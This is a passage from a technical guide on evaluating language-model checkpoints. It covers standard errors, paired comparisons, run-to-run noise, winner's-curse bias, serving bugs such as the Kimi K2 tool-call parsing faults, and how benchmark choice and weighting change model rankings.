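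Testers should write down the prompt, the answer, the checkpoint and what bothered them before they discuss it with colleagues. Comments like "It felt off" gave OpenAI little to investigate. Anthropic says users helped it find and fix the Claude Code problems by posting specific, reproducible examples. Separate notes on correctness, clarity and tone also help show whether two testers disagree about the facts or only about taste.

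When the same complaint appears in several people's notes, the team can turn it into a formal test, as Hugging Face did for switching reasoning on and off. Anthropic added an automatic check for unexpected characters after the 2025 bugs. The team should first run a new test on both the faulty version and the repaired one, because a test that gives both the same score won't catch the fault if it returns. The two versions of SmolLM3 got the same score on its benchmarks.

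## When is a score difference between two checkpoints real?

Two equally good checkpoints usually get different scores. Suppose a team's current model scores 58% on GPQA Diamond and a new checkpoint scores 61%. The new one got six more of the 198 questions right, and the team has to decide whether it is better or just lucky. A score can vary for three reasons that have nothing to do with ability:

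- *Questions.* A benchmark is a small selection from all the questions its writers could have asked, and a different selection might have favoured the other checkpoint.
- *Sampled answers.* The same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next.
- *Serving.* The software and hardware that run the model can change its answers, sometimes at random and sometimes, because of a bug, in the same way every time.

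More questions reduce the first kind of noise and more answers per question reduce the second, but neither helps against a bug.

### The standard error of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score on the draw and the accuracy the model would have on the whole supply. With $n$ questions, one answer to each and an accuracy of $p$, it is

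$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For GPQA Diamond at 60%, this gives $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/198}$, or about 3.5 points. For AIME, with 30 questions, at 50%, it gives about 9 points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time. That range is about ±7 points on GPQA Diamond and ±18 on AIME. Since $n$ is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions.

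### What avg@k removes

Averaging over several answers to each question reduces only part of this error. Let $x_i$ be the model's chance of solving question $i$. With $k$ answers per question, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x)+\frac{\text{E}[x(1-x)]}{k}\right)}.$$

The first term is the variation in difficulty between questions, and the second is sampling noise, which shrinks as $k$ grows. Since $x(1-x)$ is never more than 1/4, the standard error from sampling 64 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems is at most $\sqrt{0.25/(30\times64)}$, or about 1.1 points.

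The first term doesn't shrink, however many answers the team samples. If the model's chances on the 30 problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\text{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and question noise alone gives a standard error of 5.3 points. The 64 samples per problem that Hugging Face used for SmolLM3 therefore make an AIME score very repeatable on those 30 problems, but 30 problems are still a small sample of mathematics. Treating the 1,920 answers as separate questions would give a standard error of 1.1 points, which is far too small. With the same even spread of chances, Miller calculates that two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

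Some evaluators instead set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero. Miller advises against this. A model with a 60% chance of getting a true-or-false question right would then always get it right, and one with a 40% chance would always get it wrong. In Miller's example, this removes the sampling noise but triples $\text{Var}(x)$, the part that averaging can't reduce.

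Setting the temperature to zero changes the model's behaviour. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified at two temperatures, using the same simple harness. It solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Users who run the model at its recommended temperature of 1 would get the higher score.

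### Comparing answers to the same questions

If a question is hard for both checkpoints, it lowers both scores and doesn't affect the difference between them. A *paired comparison* makes use of this. The team subtracts the old checkpoint's score from the new one's on every question and calculates the standard error from those differences $d_i$, whose average is $\bar d$:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

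Suppose the old checkpoint solves 109 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and the new one solves 119, a lead of 5.1 points. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the team knows only the totals, it has to combine these into a standard error of 5.0 points for the difference, so the lead is only about one standard error. But suppose the team also knows that both checkpoints solved the same 104 questions, the new one alone solved 15, and the old one alone solved 5. The paired standard error is 2.2 points, so the lead is 2.3 standard errors, and the 95% range for the true difference runs from about 0.7 to 9.4 points.

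If the checkpoints had disagreed on 40 questions, 25 to 15, the totals could have been the same, but the lead would have been only 1.6 standard errors. The team therefore needs to save the result for every question.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error is usually about as large as the ordinary standard error of a single score, so the ordinary one can be used as an estimate. On GPQA Diamond, this means a lead must be roughly seven points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the three-point lead at the start of this section isn't enough.

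Pairing helps much more when the team also averages over several answers to each question. Wang finds that for two typical models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a *statistically significant* gap is 11 points with neither technique, 8 with either one, and 2 to 4 with both. A gap is significant here if equally good models would show one that large less than 5% of the time. Pairing removes much of the effect of question difficulty and averaging removes the luck of sampling, so using only one technique leaves the other source of noise.

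Wang also compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. One was ahead on SWE-bench Verified throughout, but an unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. With pairing, the lead was 1.7 standard errors, and it rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints. A small team can average results it already has this way, as long as the checkpoints are close enough in training to be nearly the same model. A steady lead on a training graph is weaker evidence by itself, because every point comes from the same questions.

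### Planning a test that can find the gain

A team can also calculate in advance the smallest true gain that a test is likely to detect. Miller's formula, for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the gain, is

$$\delta\approx2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/k}{n}}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the true difference between the two checkpoints, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their average sampling variances. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5.

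The example assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' chances of solving each question. The correlation is probably much higher for neighbouring checkpoints. At 0.95, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 4 points with ten answers per question. That is still a large gain for one change to a training recipe, so a team trying to detect a one-point improvement needs a bigger test.

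### When the usual error bars are too narrow

The formulas assume that the questions are independent. MGSM breaks this assumption because it contains the same 250 problems in ten languages, and a problem that is hard for a model in Swahili will probably be hard for it in Thai. On results from Anthropic's models, accounting for this correlation raised the standard error from 0.86 points to 1.62. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, it tripled the standard error. For MGSM, the simple remedy is to average the scores on the ten versions of each problem and compute the standard error from the 250 averages.

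The usual 95% confidence interval is also unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of various sizes and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions it did so 92.5% of the time, slightly less than the intended 95%, and smaller tests did worse. The method fails completely when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. For example, a model that solves all 30 AIME problems has a standard error of zero, which implies that its true accuracy is known exactly.

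Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single score on a small test. For 30 correct answers out of 30, it runs from about 89% to 100%. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian method and provide code.

### How much scores vary between runs

The Olmo 3 team measured how much scores change when nothing about the model does. Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models three times on each benchmark, calculated the standard deviation of each model's three scores, and averaged the results:

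| Benchmark | Answers per question | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1 | 1.48 |
| IFEval | 1 | 0.88 |
| AIME 2024 | 32 | 0.54 |
| LiveCodeBench | 10 | 0.29 |
| MMLU | 1 | 0.22 |

Lambert says LiveCodeBench was a noisy benchmark until the team began running it ten times per model. Averaging ten runs divides the noise by $\sqrt{10}$, so a single run would have a deviation of about 0.9 points. MMLU is stable with one answer per question because it has thousands of questions.

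The difference between two single runs includes noise from both, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt2$ times that of a single run. For GPQA it is about 2.1 points, so two runs of the same model will differ by more than four points about once in 20 comparisons.

These deviations don't include noise from the choice of questions, because every run used the same ones. Olmo 3 gained 5.6 points on AIME 2025 from longer RL, about ten times the deviation measured on AIME 2024, so the extra training almost certainly improved performance on the 30 AIME 2025 problems. But the gain amounts to fewer than two extra problems solved, so it is much weaker evidence of improvement on other competition mathematics. Over the same training, GPQA fell from 58.1 to 56.7, which could easily be noise.

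As a rule of thumb, Lambert treats a gap of about one point between scores announced by two companies as noise. Some tests need a much wider margin. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centred model, ran each version three times on every benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, but on one test, AA-LCR-Ar, the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2.

Agent scores also tend to be noisy. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running each combination ten times. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% with the same settings. Two attempts at a task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then follow different strategies. Two runs usually differ by less than the extremes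 of ten, and the standard deviations were at most 1.8 points, but an improvement of two or three points between single runs could still be luck.

Three runs aren't enough to estimate a standard deviation well from the total scores. Wang recommends calculating the variance of the answers to each question and averaging over questions, which uses far more of the data. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate.

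### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

A team that picks the checkpoint with the highest score will tend to overestimate it, just as a developer's arena result is inflated when it publishes only its best one. On average, the highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints scores about 1.54 standard deviations above its true level. On GPQA, where the standard deviation is 1.48 points, the overestimate is about 2.3 points with ten checkpoints and 3.3 points with 50.

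Real candidates usually differ somewhat. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. If the measured scores have a standard deviation of $s$, and a share $h^2$ of their variance comes from real differences, then the best of $K$ candidates is overrated by

$$(1-h^2)\,s\,\kappa_K$$

on average, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected highest value among $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for ten). Suppose the real differences between ten checkpoints are as large as the noise on GPQA. Then $h^2$ is one half and $s$ is 2.1 points, so the winner appears 3.2 points better than the average candidate. Half of that lead is real. Picking the winner was still worthwhile, but the team should expect about 1.6 points from it.

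Testing one change at a time doesn't avoid the problem if the team keeps only changes that raise the score. Suppose a change lowers true accuracy by one point, and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of one point. The change will appear to help about 16% of the time, by half a point on average. A team that tries many such changes will therefore adopt some of them.

Scoring the winner again with fresh answers removes the sampling luck, but not the luck of having questions that suit the winner. To remove both, the team can choose the winner on half of the questions and score it on the other half. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) used such splits to check a statistical correction for public leaderboards. On average, the correction reduced the error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

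Xu and colleagues then applied the correction to a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 entries. It lowers the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. In 2025 the leaderboard's top score rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

A winner's inflated score also affects the next comparison. If the team tests an update to the winner on the same questions and reuses the winner's old score, the update has to beat a number that is probably too high. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, this keeps the rate of false upgrades within its intended limit, though the team may also reject some real improvements. The proof requires the team to choose which update to test without looking at scores on those questions, so it doesn't cover picking the best of ten updates.

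### Errors from serving software and hardware

Even at a temperature of zero, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result. That order can depend on how many requests the server handles together and how many chips share the work. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can switch which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence in which the most probable next word changes from "eggs" to "butter".

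*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy varied across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers greatly reduced this variation. If both checkpoints run on the same setup, averaging scores over several answers is a less demanding precaution.

A serving bug is more dangerous because repeated runs can agree closely on the wrong score. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes the Kimi K2 case in detail. In a test of 4,000 requests, the service run by the model's developer, Moonshot AI, produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones. The same model served through vLLM produced only 218, a success rate below 20%. The engineer who investigated found three faults:

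- vLLM dropped a setting that the model's chat template needed, so the prompt ended after the user's message without the marker that tells the model to reply.
- When an earlier message had no text, vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
- The program that reads tool calls expected names like `functions.search:2` and discarded an entire call if the model wrote `search:2`.

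Fixes to the template raised the number of valid tool calls to 1,007 out of 1,325 attempted, or 76%. The 99.9% that Lambert reports is the share of the 4,000 requests that the server completed, whether or not the model made a valid tool call. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents these by restricting which tokens the model can produce, but vLLM had no such safeguard at the time.

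If the same bug affects both checkpoints' evaluations, a paired comparison may still rank them correctly, but the score difference can also reflect something the test wasn't meant to measure. For example, a new checkpoint might gain 20 points only because its training happened to teach it the naming format that the parser accepts.

The best way to find such bugs is to run a public model with a known score through the same setup. Moonshot later published a set of tests for companies that serve its models. The set includes AIME 2025 because long answers expose server memory faults and compression losses that short tests can miss, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

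### A decision rule for a small team

The following procedure needs little more than a spreadsheet:

1. Run a public model through the setup and confirm that its score is close to the published one. Read a few complete prompts and answers, and count the requests that failed or that the grader couldn't parse.
2. Before testing the new checkpoint, write down which benchmark should improve and the smallest gain that would matter. Use Miller's formula to choose the number of answers per question. If the test still can't detect that gain, find a larger one.
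3. Run both checkpoints with the same questions, prompts, sampling settings, software and hardware, and save every result.
4. Average the answers to each question, subtract the old checkpoint's average from the new one's, and calculate the mean difference and its paired standard error. If questions come in groups, average within each group first.
5. Treat a difference of more than two standard errors as real. Treat anything smaller as unresolved, and keep the cheaper or simpler option unless a larger test settles the matter.
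6. If the new checkpoint was the best of several, repeat the comparison on questions that played no part in choosing it, and use only the second result.

The threshold in step 5 is for one benchmark chosen in advance. A team that checks 20 benchmarks should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed, so it should confirm any surprising rise or fall with a new run. The threshold matters less when two options, such as two data mixtures, cost the same and neither has other drawbacks. Choosing the one with the higher score is then sensible even if the lead is small, as long as nobody reports the lead as an established gain.

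Even a real difference between two checkpoints may not mean that one recipe is better. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, which depends on a random seed. On one benchmark, Wang found significant score differences between models trained with different seeds more often than chance in the test would explain. Before adopting an expensive change, a team should therefore train both recipes again with new seeds and check whether the gain appears again.

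## How are benchmarks chosen and combined into a suite?

Comparing two checkpoints carefully doesn't help if the benchmark can't distinguish them. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that knowing which scores to raise is harder than raising them. A post-training team has to pick a few benchmarks out of hundreds and decide how much weight to give each.

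### Four criteria

Hugging Face judges a benchmark by four criteria: scores rise with training, noise is low, results exceed chance, and model rankings stay stable. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, give definitions that a team can calculate from the scores of several models at their saved checkpoints:

- *Monotonicity* is the rank correlation between the amount of training and the score. It is 1 if every checkpoint beats the one before, and near 0 if the score wanders.
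- *Noise* is the standard deviation of a model's last five scores, averaged over the models.
- *Non-randomness* is the gap between the best final score and the score from guessing, divided by the noise.
- *Ranking consistency* is the average agreement between the rankings of the models at neighbouring checkpoints.

*Kendall's tau* measures how closely two rankings of models agree. It is the number of pairs of models that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

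Suppose the best model scores 31% on a test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. If the noise is half a point, the model's six-point margin over chance is 12 times the noise, and the test is usable. If the noise is three points, the margin is only twice the noise.

Developers of small models have used similar measures to decide which benchmarks to drop. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), about a compact Hindi model, dropped four of its ten benchmarks because their scores were erratic or didn't follow training. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) tested SmolLM3 checkpoints on Portuguese benchmarks and found that, on some, the model needed 755 billion to more than a trillion training tokens to clearly beat the baseline. Only three benchmarks, all built from Brazilian exams, showed steady improvement with reasonably low noise.

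Both papers also calculate a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing a benchmark's average score by its standard deviation. Calculated this way, the ratio can be high even when the benchmark is useless for choosing between models, such as when they all score within a point of 95%.

### Signal and noise

A better ratio includes the differences between models. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define *signal* as the largest gap between any two models of similar training cost, and *noise* as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints. They divide each by the average score, so that benchmarks with different scales are comparable:

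$$\text{signal}=\frac{m_{\text{best}}-m_{\text{worst}}}{\bar m},\qquad\text{noise}=\frac{s}{\bar c}.$$

Here $m_{\text{best}}$, $m_{\text{worst}}$ and $\bar m$ are the highest, lowest and average scores in the group of models, and $s$ and $\bar c$ are the standard deviation and average of the scores from a single model's last few checkpoints. Suppose the group's scores range from 30% to 40% on each of two benchmarks, and the standard deviation across a single model's last checkpoints is 0.5 points on the first and 2.5 on the second. The ratios are about 20 and 4, so a two-point lead means much more on the first benchmark.

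The study covers 30 benchmarks and 375 open models. Its main experiment imitates a common task for developers, choosing a training dataset by testing the options on small models. It uses models trained on 25 different text collections, in sizes from 60 million to a billion parameters. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, the researchers checked whether the collection that led to the better benchmark score in small models also did so in billion-parameter models. The share of pairs for which it did is the benchmark's *decision accuracy*, and random guessing would give 50%.

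The ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while neither predicted it well alone. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, has little noise but also little signal, because the models' scores are close together. ARC-Challenge, a science test, separates the models' scores more, but one model's score varied by 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints.

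Heineman and colleagues also replaced the usual scores with *bits per byte*, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, divided by the answer's length. The table shows the effect when models with 150 million parameters had to predict the ranking at a billion:

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Decision accuracy | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
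| TriviaQA (facts) | 27.9 | 68.3% | 61.8 | 85.3% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 21.0 | 93.0% | 64.6 | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89.0% | 35.9 | 92.0% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 74.3% | 25.1 | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 46.0% | 7.0 | 76.7% |

Small models solve so few GSM8K problems that choosing by accuracy was worse than choosing at random. Their probability of giving the right answer still rises with training, and bits per byte measures that increase. The ratio doesn't always predict decision accuracy. With the usual scores, TriviaQA has the highest ratio of the five benchmarks but the second-lowest decision accuracy.

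Bits per byte is less suitable for evaluating an assistant. It measures how likely the model is to write the reference answer immediately, while a reasoning model may work for thousands of tokens first. It is also a form of loss, and loss was a poor guide to the quality of fine-tuned models' answers.

A smaller test can be better than a larger one. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the top 16 together had a higher ratio than the full set, with decision accuracy 2.6 points higher. They suggest that a low ratio may indicate bad questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This evidence is weak, since about seven would overlap by chance. Dropping 41 subjects also changes what the test covers, which matters if, for example, a model intended for lawyers is no longer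 tested on law.

### Cutting 44 candidates to 23

InfiX AI, a developer of language models, went further and chose a whole suite by measurement. As *InfiX-V1* (2026) explains, the team began with 44 candidates and scored them on these properties:

- *Popularity* is the number of reports that include the benchmark, out of 24 reports on base models.
- *Stability* depends on how often individual questions flip between right and wrong across checkpoints from the end of training.
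- *Separability* is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than chance would explain.
- *Split-half reliability* shows whether two halves of the questions give consistent results.
- *Redundancy* is how closely the benchmark's ranking of models matches the rankings from other benchmarks in the same field.

The team kept the most popular benchmarks unless they were redundant. It kept one benchmark from each group of near-duplicates (rank correlation above 0.6) and dropped benchmarks that were both rarely reported and of low quality. MMLU, HumanEval and MBPP (a set of basic Python problems) were removed because the suite already included a cleaner version of each. That left 23 benchmarks.

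The team then compared its suite with 5,000 random selections from the same pool, and with a suite of the most popular benchmarks in each field:

| Property | InfiX's suite | Random suites: average (middle 90%) | Popularity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 11.0 | 9.1 (7.7 to 10.5) | 12.7 |
| Separability | 74.6% | 71.8% (67.7 to 75.8) | 71.9% |
| Split-half reliability | 0.883 | 0.866 (0.842 to 0.891) | 0.867 |
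| Redundancy (lower is better) | 0.349 | 0.376 (0.337 to 0.417) | 0.409 |
| Spread between models' averages | 1.82 | 1.69 (1.42 to 1.95) | 1.56 |
| Agreement with the ranking from all 44 | 0.769 | 0.782 (0.615 to 0.923) | 0.667 |

Choosing benchmarks by popularity alone gave the most redundant suite and the least spread between models. This is a good reason not to just copy the benchmarks in other developers' announcements, because several of them may measure the same thing.

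On every measure of quality, InfiX's suite falls within the range that covers 90% of random suites, so its advantage over random selection is smaller than it looks. Only its popularity falls outside that range. The procedure was useful because it let the team keep well-known benchmarks without losing quality, but a team that can't do the analysis would lose little by drawing benchmarks at random from a sensible pool and removing obvious duplicates.

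The team kept GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, ARC-Challenge and HumanEval+ (the cleaner version of HumanEval) even though they fell below the quality floor, because dropping them would have made its results hard to compare with other published results. The team warns readers not to make much of small differences on these four benchmarks.

GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench are also central to the suite for Hugging Face's SmolLM3. InfiX and Hugging Face don't necessarily disagree, because InfiX took a single answer to each question from base models, while Hugging Face averaged over 8 or 16 answers from post-trained ones. Averaging can make a noisy benchmark steady, as it did with LiveCodeBench for Olmo 3, so a benchmark's quality depends partly on how many answers the team has the compute to generate.

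### Two setups, opposite rankings

A benchmark's name also leaves much undecided. Qian and colleagues compared six Norwegian base models with two billion parameters each, identical except for their training text. They scored the models on the same tasks in two defensible ways:

| Choice | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the question | Options hidden (cloze) | Options listed with letters |
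| Score for a question | Right or wrong | Probability of the correct answer |
| Adjustment for answer length | None | By number of characters |
| Putting tasks on one scale | Chance becomes 0, a perfect score 1 | Distance from the task's average, in standard deviations |
| Averaging | Within categories first | Over all tasks |

The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of −0.6. Six models make 15 pairs, so the two setups ranked three pairs in the same order and 12 in the opposite order. Models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top, and the best model under setup A came last under setup B. A team choosing its training data would have made nearly opposite decisions depending on which setup it used.

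The setups differ in five ways at once, so the comparison can't show which choice caused the problem. To separate the effects, Qian and colleagues tested many combinations on 26 small models and 80 tasks in four languages, and judged them by monotonicity, non-randomness and ranking consistency. Trying several prompts and including five solved examples helped consistently. The best format and score depended on model size. Smaller models gave a clearer signal when the answer options were hidden and scoring used probabilities, while lettered options and plain accuracy became more competitive for models with at least seven billion parameters.

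The same problem affects published scores. Epoch AI points out that evaluators who use the same name for a benchmark don't always run the same version or implement it in the same way. For example, few still use the code that came with GPQA Diamond. A team's scores on a popular benchmark are therefore less comparable with published ones than they seem, unless the team also copies the setup. InfiX avoided this problem by running all the rival base models itself with one configuration.

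### Do the criteria carry over to post-trained models?

These selection studies all concern base models, and there is less evidence about post-trained ones. Hugging Face applied the same four criteria to its post-training suite but didn't publish the measurements.

Noise is the best-documented of the four. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 team's repeated runs gave standard deviations of 0.25 points on MATH, 0.56 on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles and 1.24 on AlpacaEval. A team can estimate a signal-to-noise ratio from such figures and the score differences between its own checkpoints.

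Kang and colleagues found that the best checkpoint after SFT isn't always the best one after RL, so a benchmark that ranks checkpoints consistently within one training stage may not predict which will be best after the next.

The monotonicity criterion, that scores should rise steadily during training, needs to change for post-training. Nearly every skill should improve during pretraining, so a flat score suggests a bad test. Post-training often aims to improve some skills without harming others. If the score on a long-input test stays flat for weeks and then collapses, the test has detected a regression, but a rule that keeps only benchmarks with rising scores would have removed it. A fairer requirement is that the score rises after training aimed at the skill and falls after training known to damage it.

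The solved examples that helped Qian and colleagues don't transfer well to post-trained models either, since evaluators now rarely use them with these models, according to Lambert. A team would do better to test several wordings of a plain instruction.

### SmolLM3's suite

Hugging Face started from what SmolLM3 was for. The model had to follow instructions, reason well about mathematics and code, and keep the base model's abilities with long inputs and many languages. Hugging Face lists these tests:

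| Benchmark | Purpose | Prompts | Smaller version for development | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 30 | None | avg@64 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 268 (version 5) | 100 (version 4) | avg@16 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 198 | None | avg@8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 | None | Accuracy |
| MixEval Hard | Chat | 1,000 | None | Accuracy |
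| BFCL v3 | Calling tools | 4,441 | None | Mixed |
| Global MMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 590,000 | 6,400 | Accuracy |
| GSMPlus | Coping with altered questions | 10,000 | 2,400 | Accuracy |
| RULER | Long inputs | 6,500 | None | Accuracy |

The number of prompts in a benchmark is a poor guide to how much work it takes to run. AIME's 30 problems require 1,920 answers, more than MixEval requires for its 1,000 prompts. With the development versions, the whole suite takes about 26,000 answers per checkpoint, counting one for each tool-calling case. With the full versions, it would take about 620,000. Global MMLU accounts for 95% of that larger total, so nearly all the savings come from shrinking it.

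The small version loses little precision overall. At 50% accuracy, 6,400 questions give a standard error of about 0.6 points. But if the questions are split equally among 16 languages, each language has only 400, and its standard error is 2.5 points. A team that cares about a particular language should run more questions in it.

A team making its own subset can check whether the choice of questions changes the model rankings. *Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes drawing 100 random subsets of the chosen size, ranking the models on each, and averaging Kendall's tau over all pairs of rankings. It treats an average above 0.7 as high stability. The models in this check should be as close in ability as the ones the team has to choose between, since almost any subset can separate a strong model from a weak one.

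The team also ran an internal test of multi-turn reasoning that isn't in the table, and it kept the tests from pretraining to check whether post-training was eroding the base model's abilities. These included tests of common sense (HellaSwag, WinoGrande, CommonSenseQA and PIQA) and science (ARC and OpenBookQA), as well as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The team had already dropped SIQA, another common-sense test, because it was too noisy. A lower score on these older tests is worth investigating, though it may mean only that the post-trained model has stopped answering in the required format.

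Hugging Face says it should have agreed with the pretraining team on which core abilities to preserve, and built tests for them long before the base model was finished. Handling long inputs was one of the abilities SmolLM3 was supposed to keep, but RULER, which tests it, wasn't running until days before release. If RULER had shown serious damage then, the team would have had to search many training decisions for the cause, with almost no time to reverse them.

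### How weights pick the winner

Sooner or later a team has to choose one checkpoint, and the scores seldom all point the same way. Suppose checkpoint A scores 60, 50 and 80 on three tests, and checkpoint B scores 66, 52 and 73. B is better on two of them, but the winner depends on the arithmetic:

| Way of combining the scores | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 63.3 | 63.7 | B |
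| Third test counts double | 67.5 | 66.0 | A |
| Third test adjusted for 25% guessing | 61.1 | 60.7 | A |

Giving the third test slightly more weight changes the result. If it counts $w$ times as much as each of the others, A wins when $110+80w>118+73w$, or $w>8/7$ (about 1.14).

In the last row, all three tests have equal weight. Setting chance to 0 and a perfect score to 100 turns 80 into 73.3 and 73 into 64. This widens A's lead on the third test from 7 points to 9.3, which is enough to change the winner.

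Grouping tests by subject has the same effect as weighting them. If the first two tests both measure mathematics and the team averages within subjects first, the third test gets half the total weight and A wins. With a plain mean, adding another mathematics test gives mathematics even more influence, so a redundant benchmark skews the overall score as well as adding cost.

A plain mean implicitly gives more weight to tests on which scores vary more. If checkpoints range over 20 points on one test and 2 points on another, the first largely determines the differences in their means. Dividing each score by the test's usual spread removes this imbalance, but it also magnifies tiny differences on a nearly saturated test.

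A team can set the weights before seeing the results, based on what its users need, because no formula can determine whether mathematics matters more than chat. It can also limit how far any important score may fall. If the limit were a five-point drop on the third test, B couldn't replace A however high B's average was. Recalculating the winner under several reasonable sets of weights also helps. If the winner keeps changing, the average isn't enough to decide, and the team should look at the individual failures.

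### A public example of weighting

Artificial Analysis gives each of four categories a quarter of the total in version 5 of its Intelligence Index:

| Category (25% each) | Test | What the model does | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces office documents | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Automates tasks in business software | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long PDFs | 100 | 5% |
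| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Works by typing commands | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific workflows | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts or declines to answer | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers expert questions | 1,000 | 10% |

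Weighting categories equally doesn't give each task equal influence on the index. Solving one more Terminal-Bench-Science task adds about 0.21 points, while answering one more HLE-Diamond question correctly adds 0.01. The small tests also contribute most of the noise. At 60% accuracy, the choice of the 70 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks could add a standard error of up to 0.9 points to the index, compared with about 0.15 for HLE-Diamond.

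That is large compared with the gap between the top two models. At launch, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode and 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while GPT-6 Astra scored 42% and 63%. If FrontierCode's 15% weight were moved to Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra would gain about 1.2 points relative to Opus 5.5, probably enough to take the lead. Six models led at least one of the nine tests.

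The choice of tests affects the scores, as do the weights. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 of the index and 12 points behind on version 5. Much of the difference comes from new tests on which open models do badly, so comparing the two figures could mislead a reader into thinking that open models had suddenly fallen behind.

A single total also hides how a model's scores differ between categories. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26.0 but scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Someone choosing a model for office work would learn more from the knowledge work score than from the total.

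For a small post-training team, the index is more useful as an example of how to organise a suite than as a guide to which tests to include. Tests in which the model uses tools carry 70% of the weight, and the index is mainly in English. SmolLM3's developers needed to measure their model's performance in several languages and its basic instruction following, which the index doesn't test separately.

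### What to run, and how often

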